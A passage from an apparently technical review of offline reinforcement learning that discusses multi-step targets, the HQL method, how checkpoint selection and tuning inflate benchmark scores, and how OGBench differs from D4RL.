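where $L$ is the training loss with $n$-step targets and $\bar A$ is the average amount by which a recorded action falls short of the policy's own. Take $H = 1{,}000$ and $L = 0.01$. With one-step targets, the typical error is 3.2. With $n = 10$ it drops to 1.3 if recorded actions fall short by 0.001 on average, but rises to 9.1 if they fall short by 0.01. Longer targets help only when the recorded behaviour is close to optimal, an assumption that Park and colleagues had listed as a limitation.

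Xu and colleagues' method, HQL, continues a target through a recorded action only if the critic's value for that action is at least as high as its value for the best of several actions sampled from an imitation model. When Xu and colleagues inserted wrong actions into the lock's recordings, 64-step targets failed badly, and HQL had a lower error than both alternatives. After a million steps of online training on six OGBench environments, HQL reached 74% success and 8-step targets reached 49%. But with offline training alone, HQL reached 40%, compared with 34% for the closest rival in a separate comparison. In the giant AntMaze, its success rate rose from 1% offline to 87% online.

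HQL's targets are also short: 77% use one step and 17% use two, so the average is about 1.3 steps. According to the formula above, that would reduce the random part of the error by only about an eighth. Xu and colleagues say the method succeeds by choosing which targets to extend. If so, its success is weak evidence that shortening the chain of predictions is what matters.

Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, raise a more basic objection. They prove that a learner restricted to recorded segments of fixed length can fail to tell the best policy from a worse one, even with unlimited data. In one example, a greedy action gives a reward of 1 at each of $H+1$ steps and triggers a penalty of $M$ after the segment ends. With $H = 10$ and $M = 100$, the greedy policy appears to return 11 but actually returns −89, while the patient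 policy returns 0.

The proof holds for methods that truncate the return, ignoring everything after the segment. Multi-step targets account for what comes later because they end with a predicted value, and training can propagate the penalty back through that prediction as long as the state records that greed occurred. Another example removes the decisive first action from the data, so one-step learning would fail there too. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the 2025 results.

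### Tuning, checkpoints and design details

All these comparisons depend on benchmark scores. Researchers usually try several settings in the simulator and report the best score, which a user with only logged data can't do.

Choosing the setting with the best score also inflates the reported score, for the same reason that the maximum of noisy predictions is too high. If ten settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will be about 7.7 points too high on average. The inflation is larger for methods with more settings to try.

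Choosing the best checkpoint in training can matter even more. Diffusion-QL's original paper reports an AntMaze average of 75.4 at the best checkpoints, while a rerun by Yue and colleagues averaged 29.6 at the end of training. In one medium maze, the two figures were 79.8 and 0.0. The runs differ, so checkpoint selection may not explain the whole gap, but Diffusion-QL ranks well above IQL on the first average and far below it on the second. Someone with only logged data would have no way to identify the good checkpoint before the policy deteriorated.

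As recently as 2026, *Retimed Bellman Flows* reported scores from the best checkpoint of each run for its own method on 38 tasks, beside scores for other methods copied from other tables. This favours the new method unless the copied scores also come from best checkpoints. However, the new method was tuned on only one task per domain, which is stricter than tuning on every dataset.

Implementation details can also produce benchmark gains that seem to come from a new principle. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added minor design choices from newer work to the two-year-old TD3+BC. The resulting method, ReBRAC, still relies on an imitation constraint, but in the comparison published with PARS it beat TD3+BC by 40 points in AntMaze and 13 on locomotion. If a new method beats the original TD3+BC by ten points, such details may account for the whole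 lead.

The locomotion tasks have little room left to show a difference between methods. On the 12 datasets that don't consist of random behaviour, DASP averages 103.8, above the expert reference of 100, and RORL averages about 100. DASP's average over all 15 datasets is lower, at 89.0, because it scores between 24 and 33 on the three datasets of random behaviour. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the standard D4RL tasks as saturated since 2024.

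### What OGBench changes

Many newer papers instead use *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), which was introduced with 85 datasets across locomotion, manipulation and drawing. Its tasks are longer than those in D4RL, where the longest AntMaze task takes at least about 400 steps, compared with at least about 3,000 for the longest humanoid maze in OGBench. For each type of task, the designers also aimed to include at least one on which the best existing method succeeded only 20–30% of the time, so that better methods could score higher.

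Each task tests a policy on five pairs of starting states and goals. In the original version, one policy must be able to reach any goal. For ordinary offline learning, researchers fix one goal and add rewards for it to the recorded data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses 50 such tasks from ten environments as its standard set. Scripts generate the data, so researchers can change the noise or the amount without changing anything else. This makes explanations easier to test than with a fixed log, and the billion-transition experiments depended on this control.

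With offline training alone, HQL already succeeds 93% of the time in the *scene* environment, leaving little room for improvement there, but only 10% of the time in the giant humanoid maze. An average over both is a poor measure of performance in either.

Researchers using OGBench can still tune their methods in the simulator or report their best checkpoint. Its data also come from scripts, not from people or working robots. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) acknowledges that synthetic tasks differ from real ones and introduces *OCBench*, whose scripted robot arms work at different speeds, as human operators do. Xu and colleagues tested HQL on eight OCBench tasks, with episodes of up to 5,000 steps. Targets of 200 steps did worse than targets of 100 on seven of the eight, as the formula predicts for imperfect recordings, but each result comes from a single training run.
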